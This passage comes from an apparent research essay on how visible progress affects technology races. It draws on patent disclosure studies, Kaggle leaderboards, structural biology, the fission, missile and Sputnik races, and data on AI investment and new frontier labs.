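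Followers can also pay for an invention instead of racing to match it. After the law, biomedical companies signed licensing deals about ten months sooner, often shortly after the patent application became public, according to *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2025) found that companies cooperated more and charged higher markups after a reform made patent applications widely accessible. The share of patents that were not disruptive rose substantially, and some companies patented less and relied more on secrecy. Visibility may thus have made patented progress more incremental and led companies to keep some of their bolder work secret.

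### How investors responded

Earlier publication also changed who owned the companies that had to disclose. IESE's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* (2026) summarises a study by Ivan Blanco, Sergio Garcia and David Wehrheim of 1,916 companies that did research between 1999 and 2002. Short-term investors bought shares in the companies most affected by the law before their patent applications became public, and many sold afterwards. Long-term investors did not change their holdings.

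The early buyers relied on private information or clues such as a rise in hiring or research spending. A company's progress can therefore be partly visible before it announces anything. The study tracked ownership only of the disclosing companies, so it can't show whether investors also put money into their rivals. The study period also includes the collapse of internet shares, which may have affected research-heavy companies in unusual ways.

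Investor pressure can change the kind of research companies do. IESE Insight's *Does more disclosure always create value?* describes research on listed EU companies between 2003 and 2016, when the EU first required quarterly reports and then relaxed the rule. Under more frequent reporting, companies that were weak at research spent less on it, mostly by cutting projects with little chance of success. Strong ones explored a narrower range of technologies and favoured smaller, more predictable improvements. These reports covered finances rather than technical progress, but leading AI companies with impatient investors might respond similarly.

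### Disclosure as a deterrent

Some companies want their rivals to see what they have invented. Glaeser and Landsman (2019), in *Deterrent Disclosure*, studied 206,636 successful patent applications that publicly listed companies filed in the United States between late 2000 and 2006. On average, the companies could have kept an application secret for 949 days, but it became public after 446 days.

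Companies disclosed sooner when they faced more competition for customers. In industries one standard deviation more concentrated than average, and so less competitive, they disclosed about three months later. Early disclosure might itself drive competitors away, so to separate cause from effect, Glaeser and Landsman also looked at import tariffs. Companies disclosed sooner when a tariff cut exposed them to foreign competition and later when a tariff rose. These shifts did not begin before the tariffs changed.

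Competition over technology had the opposite effect. Apple and Intel, for example, worked on similar technologies without selling competing products, while Apple and Nokia competed for smartphone buyers. Companies took longer to disclose inventions that others were likely to build on, although a second measure of technological competition showed no effect. Leading AI companies compete for customers and work on similar technologies, so they have reasons both to publicise and to hide their advances.

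There is some evidence that disclosure steered rivals away. When an invention had been public for twice as long by the time the patent office approved it, competitors' products were about 0.7 to 1 per cent less similar to the patenting company's some three years later. The difference is small and only just statistically significant.

It is also unclear how many of these companies were trying to deter anyone. Hegde and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of applicants ask for publication before 18 months. Most of the "early" disclosures therefore probably came from companies that could have chosen secrecy but let their applications be published at the usual 18 months.

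Whether disclosure deters rivals seems to depend on the industry. Glaeser and Landsman cite a 2014 study by James, which found that competitors patented more when makers of communications equipment disclosed more about their research, but less when drug companies did. The result for drugs fits Zhang's finding that developers invested less after a strong rival announced a trial. One possible reason is that a patent on a drug can keep others from selling it, whereas many communications products combine ideas from several companies. AI is probably closer to communications equipment, because a patent can seldom stop a rival from training a similar model.

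Companies that are behind in a race also use disclosure. In 2011 the United States decided to award patents to the first inventor to file an application instead of the first to invent, which put slow filers at a disadvantage. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025) found in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* that companies then published more scientific papers in the areas where they lagged. A published result can prevent anyone else from patenting the same idea, so a company that expects to lose the race may still be able to reduce the value of winning.

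### Public leaderboards

Patents come out months after the work, in a single document, whereas progress in prediction contests is visible almost continuously, as it is in much of AI. On the website Kaggle, sponsors offer prizes for the most accurate predictions of outcomes such as insurance claims. Teams can submit many attempts, and a public leaderboard immediately shows each attempt's score but not the team's method.

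Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, analysed 57 prediction contests with an average prize of about $30,000 and an average of 894 teams. Weaker teams were more likely to give up the further they fell behind. About 6 per cent of all submissions were a team's last, and this share rose by 2.8 percentage points for each standard deviation between the team's score and the best score so far. Among the quarter of teams with the highest scores, the share did not rise with the gap.

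Lemus and Marshall also compared the number of submissions shortly before and after someone raised the best score by at least 0.01. In a contest of average length, the comparison covered about four days on either side of the increase.

| Teams | Change in submissions after a jump in the best score |
|---|---|
| All | −2% |
| Finished outside the top 50 | −5% |
| Finished in the top 50 | +1% (may be chance) |
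| Finished outside the top 10 | −4% |
| Finished in the top 10 | +5% |

A visible jump slightly reduced total effort but concentrated it among the strongest teams, much as patent-race models with a lead signal predict. But Lemus and Marshall grouped teams by their final rank. A team that responded to a jump by working harder was more likely to finish in the top ten, so the figures probably exaggerate how differently the strongest teams reacted from the others.

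All the Kaggle contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall could not compare them directly with contests that hid the scores. Instead, they built a model of how teams decide whether to continue, fitted it to the data and simulated the same contests without a leaderboard. The leaderboard increased submissions by 21 per cent on average, mostly from stronger players, and improved the best score by 1.7 per cent. In about a fifth of contests, however, the best score would have been higher without a leaderboard.

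The leaderboard increased effort most when submissions were expensive relative to the prize and when strong teams' scores varied widely. When scores vary widely, the lead changes often, so trailing teams have more reason to keep trying. Both conditions seem to apply to AI, where training runs are expensive and several companies have held the lead. The estimates also suggest that in most contests the teams together spent more than the prize was worth, which resembles the wasteful duplication in Loury's model.

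Lemus and Marshall ran their own contests on Kaggle to check these results without relying on the model. They recruited 220 students, divided them at random into 44 contests of five people, and gave half the contests a leaderboard. The contests lasted ten days and the prize was a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 for those without one. The best scores were also higher with a leaderboard.

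The gap is much larger than in the simulations, perhaps because students in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback. Some may have stopped because they could not tell whether their own work was improving, rather than because they could not see how their rivals were doing.

The leaderboard had no clear effect on entry. About 71 per cent of the invited students took part in contests with a leaderboard and 65 per cent in those without, a difference that could be due to chance. All the students had already volunteered, so the experiment hardly tests whether visible progress attracts outsiders. In the larger Kaggle contests, new teams kept joining at a steady rate until the end, even though they could see how far ahead the leaders were. But joining was cheap. Lemus and Marshall estimate that a submission cost a team $171 on average.

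Kaggle teams do not seem to have saved their best results for the end. Large improvements came at an even rate after the early part of the contests, which Lemus and Marshall left out. But in the Netflix Prize, teams mostly posted their progress near the deadlines. A Kaggle team has to submit its predictions to find out how good they are, so it loses that feedback if it holds back. AI companies can test their models privately, so they have more control over when rivals learn of an advance.

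### Speed and quality in structural biology

Patent data and leaderboards show how hard people compete, but not how careful they are. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, study structural biology, where both are recorded. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

The archive scores each structure in several ways. For structures based on X-rays, Hill and Stein combined three measures: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the proposed shape fits data that the scientists set aside for checking, and how many of its angles are physically implausible. Scientists can usually improve these scores by spending more time on a project, but a rival may publish first.

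Some proteins matter more than others, for instance because they could help scientists design a drug. Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the number of earlier papers about the protein. Using 16,215 structures from university and company scientists, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

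The more important proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race, meaning that a second team had already deposited a very similar structure when the first team's became public. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months (11 per cent) sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, or might attract scientists who are careless anyway. Hill and Stein tested the first explanation by adjusting for protein size, which is a good guide to difficulty, and the second by comparing projects led by the same senior scientist. The table converts their estimates into the gap in quality between the more and less important proteins.

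| What the comparison adjusts for | Quality gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Year of deposit | 0.67 |
| Year and protein size | 0.61 |
| Year and senior scientist | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.45 |

About two-thirds of the gap remains after all three adjustments. The gap also appears among structures published in the same journal, so different editorial standards do not explain it.

Another test looks at publicly funded groups that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. Their scientists care less about being first, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If important proteins were harder to map for reasons other than size, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen just as steeply for those proteins. It fell less steeply, and the groups spent slightly more time on important proteins, not less.

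Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists from several fields and randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. When the scientists believed a project was very competitive, they said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. This is the study's most direct evidence that competition reduces care, although it relies on what scientists said they would do.

The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on quality. The recorded time starts when scientists collect their X-ray data, so it leaves out the often longer task of growing a protein crystal. The difference in speed was also no longer statistically significant in the comparison of projects by the same senior scientist.

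The scientists in this study could not see each other's progress. They could see only that a protein was important, and could guess that others had noticed too. Hiding progress therefore doesn't prevent rushing once everyone knows a goal is worth pursuing. The study can't show whether scientists would have been more or less careful if they had known how close their rivals were.

The scientists rushed even though the prize was not winner-takes-all. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that those who lost one of these races were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, though they received less attention than the winners. AI companies might likewise cut corners for a modest advantage, even in a market with room for several of them.

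### Money, secrecy and shared harm

The clearest lesson for AI is that competitors already close to the front try harder when they can see others' progress. Earlier patent publication led established companies to spend more on research, and the Kaggle leaderboard led strong players to make more submissions. Leading AI companies also have the skills to respond, and they may respond more strongly because their potential rewards are much larger.

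The evidence on entry applies less well to frontier AI. A Kaggle team needs a computer and some free time, and most of the patent studies follow companies that already have research departments. Newcomers to frontier AI need far more money, so a visible advance has to convince investors as well as founders. Visibility could therefore have little effect on the number of serious entrants for years, then a large effect when investors change their minds.

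News of a patent discourages rivals partly because the patent gives its owner some protection in return for publishing how the invention works. An AI company that announces an advance usually gets no right to stop others from using the same approach, but it can publish its results while hiding its methods, which patent applicants are not supposed to do.

The difference in harm matters most for the safety margin. A poor protein structure can mislead other scientists, but they can usually correct it, whereas nobody could repair a catastrophic AI accident through later work. Hill and Stein found that later work recovered most of the lost quality, at a cost of about $120,000 for a typical structure. They estimated that the total cost of improving rushed structures since 1971 was between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

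An AI developer, unlike a hurried biologist, could suffer from its own accident, but the models of shared danger show why it might still take less care than the public would want. Rushing could also be harder to detect in AI, because companies largely choose which safety tests to run and how much of the results to publish, whereas the Protein Data Bank applies the same quality tests to every X-ray structure.

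## Past races: nuclear fission, missiles and satellites

The early races for nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites were much more dangerous than contests over patents or protein structures. How much rivals could see also varied from one race to another. Physicists published their first results on nuclear fission in open journals. The Soviet Union hid its missile force but boasted about it, and then launched the satellite Sputnik, which the whole world could see.

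### The fission papers of 1939

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split atom released enough neutrons to split others, the resulting chain reaction might power a city or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep such results from Germany. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's efforts.

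On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing. Two days later Enrico Fermi of Columbia University told Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. The French had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited. On 16 March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

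Columbia's physicists had found the same thing and asked their journal to delay their papers. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the crucial number. He also argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would have to stay silent too, because otherwise they could read his results without him seeing theirs.

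On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals to prove who was first, the journals would hold them back, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a second American group promised to cooperate.

The French refused within about a week, saying the plan came too late because the American press had already heard about similar work. According to Weart, they also believed in open science, needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact. On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible.

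Governments soon took an interest. The table draws on Weart and on Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

| Country | What prompted action | First official steps |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The French paper of 22 April 1939 | Physicists met under the education ministry on 29 April, and the army took over in September |
| Britain | The same paper | The physicist George Thomson warned the government and began experiments |
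| United States | Szilard's fear of a German bomb, which Albert Einstein put to President Roosevelt in a letter delivered in October 1939 | A committee that was still doing almost nothing in April 1940 |
| Soviet Union | A *New York Times* article of 5 May 1940 on uranium research | The Academy of Sciences had a uranium commission by the end of July |
| Japan | A physicist's chance conversation with a general on a train in early summer 1940 | An army report in October 1940 and a feasibility study from April 1941 |

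The German meeting came a week after the French paper, which is unusually clear evidence that a published result can prompt a country to enter a race. But the project stayed small and lost physicists to the army until the army took charge on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. The outbreak of war raised the project's priority more than any paper did.

Japan's experience shows that learning a bomb is feasible may not be enough to make a country race to build one. Its leading nuclear physicist understood what fission might make possible and had two cyclotrons, machines for studying atomic nuclei, when Germany had none. But according to Plokhy, Japan had no scientists lobbying for a bomb, and its government did not expect a rival to build one. Soviet officials were also slow to act. When two physicists in Kharkiv proposed a uranium bomb in October 1940, senior scientists judged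 it impractical, as the Wilson Center's *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel* records.

Szilard's plan probably would not have kept Germany out. Germans had discovered fission, and Columbia's physicists needed only weeks to match the first French result. The April paper therefore probably affected when governments began their programmes more than whether they did.

### What the later silence revealed

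American physicists began censoring themselves in earnest in June 1940, as France was falling. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. By then Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own and persuaded two other physicists to do the same. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding this, and kept it secret only after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. German scientists later wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Hiding Fermi's result may thus have slowed a rival already in the race.

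But other physicists could notice that the papers had stopped. Georgii Flerov, who had been urging the Soviet Union to resume nuclear research, looked for new American papers on the subject and found none. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to ask for a Soviet one.

A 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books doubted that the letter would have been enough by itself. Soviet spies had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that this report reached Moscow in October 1941 and nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and the head of the secret police suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. So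 the silence alerted a physicist, but it is unclear how much it influenced Stalin.

### After Hiroshima

The largest Soviet response followed a sudden, very public American success. In early 1945 the Soviet bomb project employed perhaps 1,000 people, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium.

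This comparison within one country suggests that gradual publication brought the Soviet Union into the field and a sudden demonstration made it race. But the war ended in the same month as the demonstration, which freed people and money. Soviet scientists also had details of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and an official American report helped them choose between methods. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the demonstration, so the American lead neither deterred it nor lasted long.

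The next stage of the race, to build the hydrogen bomb, suggests that both visible and hidden progress can make rivals hurry. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), writes that President Truman's decision in January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the American tests of 1952 and 1954, made the Soviet effort more urgent. The United States knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before its first test in August 1953, but assumed that the Soviet Union was working as hard as it could.

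There is less evidence about the safety margin. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some worried until after the first test in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat was in sight. Learning that a rival has failed may therefore not restore caution, although the United States was still at war with Japan and may have hurried for that reason.

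The Soviet Union, which was behind in the race, took risks with its own people. Before the 1953 test, it expected fallout over a wide area but evacuated many nearby residents only at the last minute. But Stalin's government had also used prisoners to mine uranium and build reactors, so it might have been careless even without a rival.

### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The test was real, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then exaggerated missile production. That October he said that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced mass production. But the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational site, according to Bird and Bird's CIA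 study in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

American intelligence agencies could not check the boasts, and their estimates varied widely.

| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, in 1960 | About 200 |
| US Army and Navy, in 1960 | About 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| US Air Force, dissenting in September 1961 | About 50 |

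According to the September estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the Soviet Union might have had only a few launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 1961 the Soviet Union actually had 4 missiles and the United States had 40.

Deception was only one cause of the error. When nobody can see what a rival has, people can choose the estimate that suits them. Bird and Bird point out that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, the service likely to gain most from an exaggerated threat. Politicians who wanted to discredit President Eisenhower used leaked estimates against him.

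Better information ended the dispute. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier flights by U-2 spy planes. Over the following year, satellite photographs showed that many suspected missile sites did not exist, and a Soviet colonel who was spying for the West reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

But the United States kept building missiles after learning that it was ahead, and added over nine-tenths of the more than 1,000 ICBMs it had by 1965 after that point. That total was roughly three to four times the 250 to 350 launchers that its intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have by then. In March 1963 those agencies had found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*.

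The United States had probably ordered some of the missiles before it learned that it was not behind, and the September 1961 estimate still projected rapid growth in the Soviet missile force from late 1962. Even so, fear of being behind can explain why the United States hurried at first, but not why it built so many missiles.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Each country had known that the other was working on one, but the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority. He now treated the delayed American programme, Vanguard, as more urgent. A launch attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

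Nobody could have developed a satellite and its rocket from nothing in that time, so the United States must already have been close. Its quick response fits the prediction that a rival tries harder when it learns that it is only narrowly behind. But most of the work came before the news, so a fast response may be weak evidence of new effort.

The longer-term changes are better evidence of increased effort. In 1958 the United States founded NASA, its civilian space agency, and ARPA, a military agency for advanced research. Bird and Bird credit the Soviet missile and satellite successes of 1957 with prompting new science and engineering studies, financial help for students, and new or faster funding for about a dozen weapons programmes. From 1964 to 1966, NASA received over 4 per cent of the federal budget. Sputnik accounts for only part of that spending, because later events, including the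 first human spaceflight and the American decision to go to the Moon, also contributed.

The US response to Sputnik lasted for years and went well beyond satellites. This may be partly because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik with a version of its ICBM, which made the launch evidence about missiles too. A visible success in one technology can make people more likely to believe a claim about another, even if that claim is false.

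### Do the cases fit the theory?

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate their formal model, in which rivals trade safety for speed. They classify each case by how far the laggard trailed a capable leader and by whether capabilities were public.

| What rivals knew | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons programme | High risk: the ICBM race |
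| Capabilities public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In their reading of the ICBM race, the United States hurried because it wrongly believed it was far behind. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly disclosing its capabilities. The first claim fits the record up to 1961. The second is plausible if the disclosure had shown how few missiles the Soviet Union had. But the Soviet Union had hoped that the United States would give up if it seemed hopelessly behind, and proof of a large Soviet force might well have alarmed Washington further.

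The space race is harder to separate from the ICBM race than it appears in the table. The same two countries ran both races in the same years, and American spending responded to both at once. The space race is also weak evidence that racing reduces safety margins. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it was probably less risky than many other technology races, and the accident they mention, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon.

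The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits most countries not to build nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil stay out partly because they can see they are too far behind for a race to be worthwhile. Countries that stay out also receive help with civilian nuclear technology, and those that don't may face punishment, so the visible gap is only one possible reason they stay out.

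The Soviet Union after Hiroshima would belong in the same cell of the table. It could see that it was far behind but still raced as hard as it could. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for such exceptions when enmity is high, as with North Korea. If enmity is high enough, a large visible lead may therefore provoke a rival instead of discouraging it.

South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that this didn't prompt its rivals to build their own. But the table requires a rival close behind, and it is unclear which rival was that close or could have raced if it had known. The secrecy was also incomplete, because the United States was suspicious enough to stop selling South Africa nuclear fuel.

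The timing of secrecy over fission also doesn't fully fit their account. They argue that scientists published freely while success was uncertain and became secretive as the route to a bomb became clearer, but Weart's evidence suggests that the war mattered more. When the American physicist Ernest Lawrence accepted Breit's plan in 1940, he wrote that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

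Emery-Xu and colleagues have only one case in each cell, so a different choice of case could reverse a prediction, and they knew how each case ended when they chose it. War or the threat of war also affected secrecy, spending and caution while visibility was changing. The cases do show that a published result can bring in a competitor within a week, an unsupported boast can lead a rival to overestimate its opponent, and a public success can lead to years of spending. They can't show how often any of this happens, partly because historians write mostly about the races that took place. Physicists in many countries could read the fission papers of 1939, but most of their governments never tried to build a bomb.

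## New companies and funding after AI advances

Governments decided whether to enter the race for the atomic bomb, but in AI, founders and investors make most of these decisions, and their deals are recorded. Private investment in AI tripled between 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 2025. But the number of new AI companies rose sharply only in 2025, and few of them are trying to build the most advanced models.

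### Investment and new companies since 2020

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes yearly figures on private investment in AI, mostly venture capital and private equity, with a separate figure for *generative AI*, which produces text, images or computer code. The table draws on its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The generative AI figures for 2022 and 2023 were calculated from the growth rates in the 2025 edition.

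| Year | Private AI investment, $ billion | Generative AI, $ billion | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 73.8 | – | 1,406 |
| 2021 | 145.4 | – | 1,876 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | about 4 | 1,601 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | about 29 | 1,891 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 33.9 | 2,049 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 170.9 | 3,499 |

Entry was already growing quickly before ChatGPT. The bank MUFG reproduces the Stanford count back to 2013, when it stood at 495. The count grew by about 18 per cent a year until 2021, but by only 3 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024. Even after a 71 per cent jump in 2025, the count was slightly below the roughly 3,650 that the trend up to 2021 would have produced. This comparison is sensitive to the last year included in the trend, because 2021 was a boom year. Extending the trend up to 2020 instead gives about 2,960 for 2025, and the actual figure is 18 per cent higher. The count is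 therefore at best weak evidence that ChatGPT and its successors raised entry above what it would otherwise have been.

The count is also rough. According to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), it relies on keyword searches of company descriptions and websites, and includes companies that raised more than $1.5 million. A company that starts calling its product "AI" can therefore look like a new entrant. Revisions to the data can also change the growth rates. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put the 2023 count at 1,812, up 40.6 per cent in a year, but the revised figures in the table give an increase of only 18 per cent, mostly because the count for 2022 went up. The 71 per cent increase for 2025 could shrink in the same way.

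### Whether the money was new

In 2023, generative AI companies raised about $25 billion more than in 2022, while all other AI companies raised about $33 billion less. ChatGPT therefore first affected which AI companies got funding rather than how much funding there was in total.

Some companies shifted toward generative AI to attract funding. Aakrit Prasad, who runs the software company AptEdge, told Carta, which provides software to startups, that without generative AI "people don't even want to meet". AptEdge had used AI since it started, but began to rely heavily on generative AI only after ChatGPT came out. Companies like this can add to the generative AI total without anyone new entering the field.

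By 2025 generative AI was no longer drawing money away from other kinds of AI, which raised about $174 billion that year, up from $109 billion in 2022. (Stanford HAI says generative AI investment grew by more than 200 per cent in 2025, but the table implies about 400 per cent, so Stanford HAI may since have raised its figure for 2024.) But generative AI may have drawn some money away from startups outside AI. MUFG cites estimates from the data company PitchBook that AI took about 65 per cent of American venture capital in 2025, up from 25 per cent in 2023.

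Investors around the world could see ChatGPT, but their responses differed by region. Stanford HAI reports that in 2023, private AI investment rose by 22 per cent in the United States but fell by 14 per cent in the European Union and Britain and by 44 per cent in China. The Chinese figure excludes state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

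The series also leaves out what large companies spend on their own AI (Our World in Data, *External funding for privately held generative AI companies*, 2026). If an established company such as Alibaba or Meta begins training advanced models with its own money, the race gains a competitor but the investment figures don't change.

### More companies or larger rounds

Total investment is the number of deals times their average size, so we can see which of the two grew. The table uses the three Stanford reports and leaves out deals of undisclosed size.

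| Period | Number of deals | Average deal | Total investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | −10% | +4% | −7% |
| 2023 to 2024 | +1% | +44% | +45% |
| 2024 to 2025 | +56% | +46% | +128% |

Funding grew in 2024 almost entirely because deals got larger, and in 2025 about equally because deals got larger and more numerous. Most of the additional deals in 2025 were for less than $50 million. Investors made 4,464 deals of that size, about 1,500 more than in 2024. The number of deals above $1 billion also rose, from 15 to 28.

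A few companies received much of the money. PitchBook, which counts deals differently, puts venture investment in AI at $244 billion in 2025. Four deals made up 30 per cent of that, including $40 billion for OpenAI and $13 billion for Anthropic. PitchBook counted 7,176 AI deals that year, well below the peak of about 10,000 in 2021. The two sources therefore differ on whether more AI companies are raising money than in the last boom, but both show far more money being invested.

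Investment in generative AI is even more concentrated. Generative AI companies received half of all private AI investment in 2025, but made up only 311 of the 3,499 newly funded AI companies. That number rose 45 per cent from 214 in 2024, a smaller increase than for AI companies overall. Investors in generative AI seem to have mostly given more money to companies that already had the technology.

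### Startups that use AI

Most of the new companies use advanced models rather than build them. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares American startup formation before and after ChatGPT's release. Formation rose about 20 per cent more in industries whose work overlaps heavily with the tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude than in industries with little overlap. The difference appeared in the first months of 2023 and then grew.

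Bena and colleagues distinguish startups that sell new AI products from those that only use AI to do ordinary work more cheaply. The first kind makes up a growing share. But many of the new companies are small and outside the usual technology centres, and their founders emphasize technical skills more than fundraising experience. Few of them could pay to train a leading model.

*AI as "Co-founder"* found a similar pattern in China. The study divides the country into about 160,000 small areas and compares those where inventors had filed many AI patents before 2019 with those where they had filed few (*AI as Cofounder*, presentation). After ChatGPT's release, the areas with more AI expertise gained about 51,000 extra new firms per quarter, or 6 per cent of all new firms in China (*AI as "Co-founder"*, 2025). Small firms accounted for the increase, and the number of large new firms in these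 areas fell. More of the founders were starting their first business.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* that American venture capital moved towards smaller and more frequent investments after ChatGPT's release. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, investors who specialized in the most affected industries made about 8 per cent more investments, while their first rounds shrank by about 12 per cent. If both figures apply to the same deals, these investors funded more companies with slightly less money in total.

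Impink and Wright, in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools*, compared similar software startups with and without generative AI. Those that used it to develop products raised 15 per cent less funding, especially in markets where many rivals were doing the same. But startups aiming at broad markets raised 30 per cent more if they adopted it within six months of its release. An AI advance that everyone sees may draw in many companies and then leave most of them with little to distinguish them.

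### Who tried to build leading models

Companies at the frontier need far more than the $1.5 million that puts a startup in the Stanford count. Training one frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. The table lists some of the best-known companies that have tried to compete at the frontier since 2019.

| Company | Founded | First widely known language model |
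|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (China) | 2019 | GLM-130B, August 2022 |
| Anthropic (US) | 2021 | Claude, March 2023 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | March 2023 | Kimi, October 2023 |
| xAI (US) | March 2023 | Grok, November 2023 |
| Mistral (France) | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 |
| DeepSeek (China) | July 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 |

Four of the six companies started between March and July 2023, within eight months of ChatGPT's release. This looks like the kind of rush that Anderson, Smith and Park modelled. It is probably the best sign in the record that a visible advance brought serious competitors into the race.

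ChatGPT was only one reason xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were founded when they were. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had co-founded OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders years earlier. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, where they had worked on similar models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that had bought thousands of AI chips before ChatGPT existed. News of ChatGPT may have mattered less to these founders, who already knew the technology, than to the investors they approached.

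Companies can enter the race without a public breakthrough to prompt them, as Anthropic did. According to Axios, its founders were OpenAI executives who left after disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release powerful models. They knew what OpenAI's models could do because they had worked there.

### The research-led laboratories

Since 2024, well-known researchers have founded another group of companies, often called "neolabs", to pursue AGI or superintelligence. The table shows forecasts from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* of when six of them will first have a frontier model, meaning one that ranks among the top five or that independent experts judge to be of that class. The ranges are wide, and "never" means that the forecasters gave a substantial chance that the company will never develop such a model.

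| Company and founder | Started | Money raised | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | June 2024 | about $8 billion | April 2031 | 2027–2039 |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | March 2024 | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 | 2028–never |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | February 2025 | over $2 billion | January 2032 | 2028–2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | late 2025 | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | 2029–never |
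| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | January 2038 | 2029–never |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | late 2025 | about $1 billion | June 2039 | 2030–never |

Discovery Loop closed its first round after FutureSearch made its forecast, so the figure for the company comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news digest that cites the Financial Times.

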